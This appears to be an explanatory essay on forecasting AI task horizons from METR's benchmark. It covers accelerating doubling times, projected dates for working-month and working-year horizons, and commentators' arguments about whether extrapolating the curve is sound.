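If AI speeds up its own development, each doubling could take less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes d months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of its predecessor. All the doublings together, however many there are, then take

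d / (1 − r)

The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months.

| Each doubling takes | Time to reach 2,000 hours (a working year) | Time until the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 20 months | Never |
| 10% less time | 16 months | 36 months |
| 20% less time | 13 months | 18 months |
| 30% less time | 10 months | 12 months |

Shortages of chips or slow experiments would interrupt the process before it reached infinity. The table shows how much the forecast depends on the rate of acceleration, which nobody can yet measure. In the second row, the first three doublings take 3.6, 3.2 and 2.9 months, which is too close to a steady 3.6 to tell apart using METR's data. thezvi also warns that small differences in this rate can change the dates dramatically.

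This is the background to Cotra's remark, quoted by Mother Jones, that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also says the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. In March 2025, METR compared its exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and the exponential fitted much better. That is evidence against runaway growth in the older data, but it can't rule out a feedback loop that started later.

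### Which horizon would mean that a job is automated

The date when the line will reach a given task length is easy to calculate. The table starts from 40 hours in mid-September 2026 and uses Malo and colleagues' definitions of a working month and year.

| Horizon | Doubling every 110 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | April 2027 | June 2027 | October 2027 |
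| Working year (2,000 hours) | May 2028 | September 2028 | September 2029 |

Neither length marks the point at which AI can do somebody's job. METR rejects that reading even for an eight-hour horizon, because its tasks cover mainly software and suit a newcomer better than an experienced employee. Some of these differences can be converted into a delay. If an employer needs 95% success and the model's success curve has a slope of 0.6, the usable horizon is one-thirtieth of the 50% horizon. Closing that gap takes 4.9 doublings, or about 18 months at the current rate. If an experienced employee is ten times as fast as METR's newcomers, that adds another year.

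Naam makes a similar calculation and notes that exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. But he thinks the gap between tests and real work is widening, in which case a fixed delay is too optimistic.

Cotra suggests that the threshold might come sooner than the length of real projects implies, because long projects may be easier to divide. Several people can share a month of work on a shopping website, with one building the checkout and another the inventory panel, but they can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test. If most long projects consist of shorter tasks, agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

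She doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. But if it works even partly, horizons measured by the time one person needs would rise much faster once tasks became easy to divide, and a forecast from a line fitted to shorter tasks would be too low. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty instead by the calendar time a large team would need.

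Forecasting automation also takes a lot of judgement beyond extending the curve. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research and development, without any human help, by the end of 2026. She couldn't infer from the horizon alone how much research judgement and creativity the work requires, or when models would acquire them.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments agree in advance to revisit their plans when AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. This wouldn't depend on correctly predicting when AI will reach either threshold. Officials would still have to agree on how to measure each one, and METR's tests and OpenAI's internal records could produce very different results for several-week projects.

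### The case for and against extrapolating

According to Witkin, the AI Futures Project has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". One advantage of extrapolation is that anyone can repeat it and check whether it failed. In 2026, forecasters who stayed close to the old trend mostly underestimated the gains, and the S-shaped curves that bent away from it also did badly. Sarma and colleagues are wary of forecasts in general but grant that trends in compute, investment and scaling laws (the regular relations between a model's resources and its performance) provide real information about the future.

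Moore's Law is also a precedent. The Indian Express says it held for more than 50 years, but its rate changed. Gordon Moore first expected a doubling every year, then in 1975 revised this to every two years. Over a decade, doubling every year gives about 1,000-fold growth, while doubling every two years gives 32-fold. A forecaster in 1970 could therefore have correctly predicted that exponential growth would continue but still badly misjudged the level it would reach by 1985.

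Witkin objects to more than the slope. He thinks METR's benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, however long its curve keeps rising. *The latest AI scaling graph* gives an example of the kind of claim he has in mind, which people were posting in spring 2025, that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks longer than an hour. OpenAI estimates that in March 2026 its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves, so the critics were right to doubt the claim, at least for that kind of work.

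In 2025, Second Thoughts praised METR's method for making a long trend line possible, but argued that the study provided little evidence about when AI could replace most workers, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The praise still holds up well, but the argument has weakened because it relied on a doubling time of seven months.

Extending the line has predicted METR's own results a year ahead tolerably well, with errors of around one doubling when the forecaster used a recent rate. Forecasts about real work are better made by extending a record of real work. Between March and October, the 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's figures doubled about every five months, reaching 133 minutes. At that rate, its agents would reach a working week in the middle of 2028, almost two years after GPT-6 Astra reached that length on METR's tests. This forecast needs several more months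 of data before anyone should rely on it, because it rests on two points, which a line always fits perfectly, leaving nothing from which to calculate a prediction interval.
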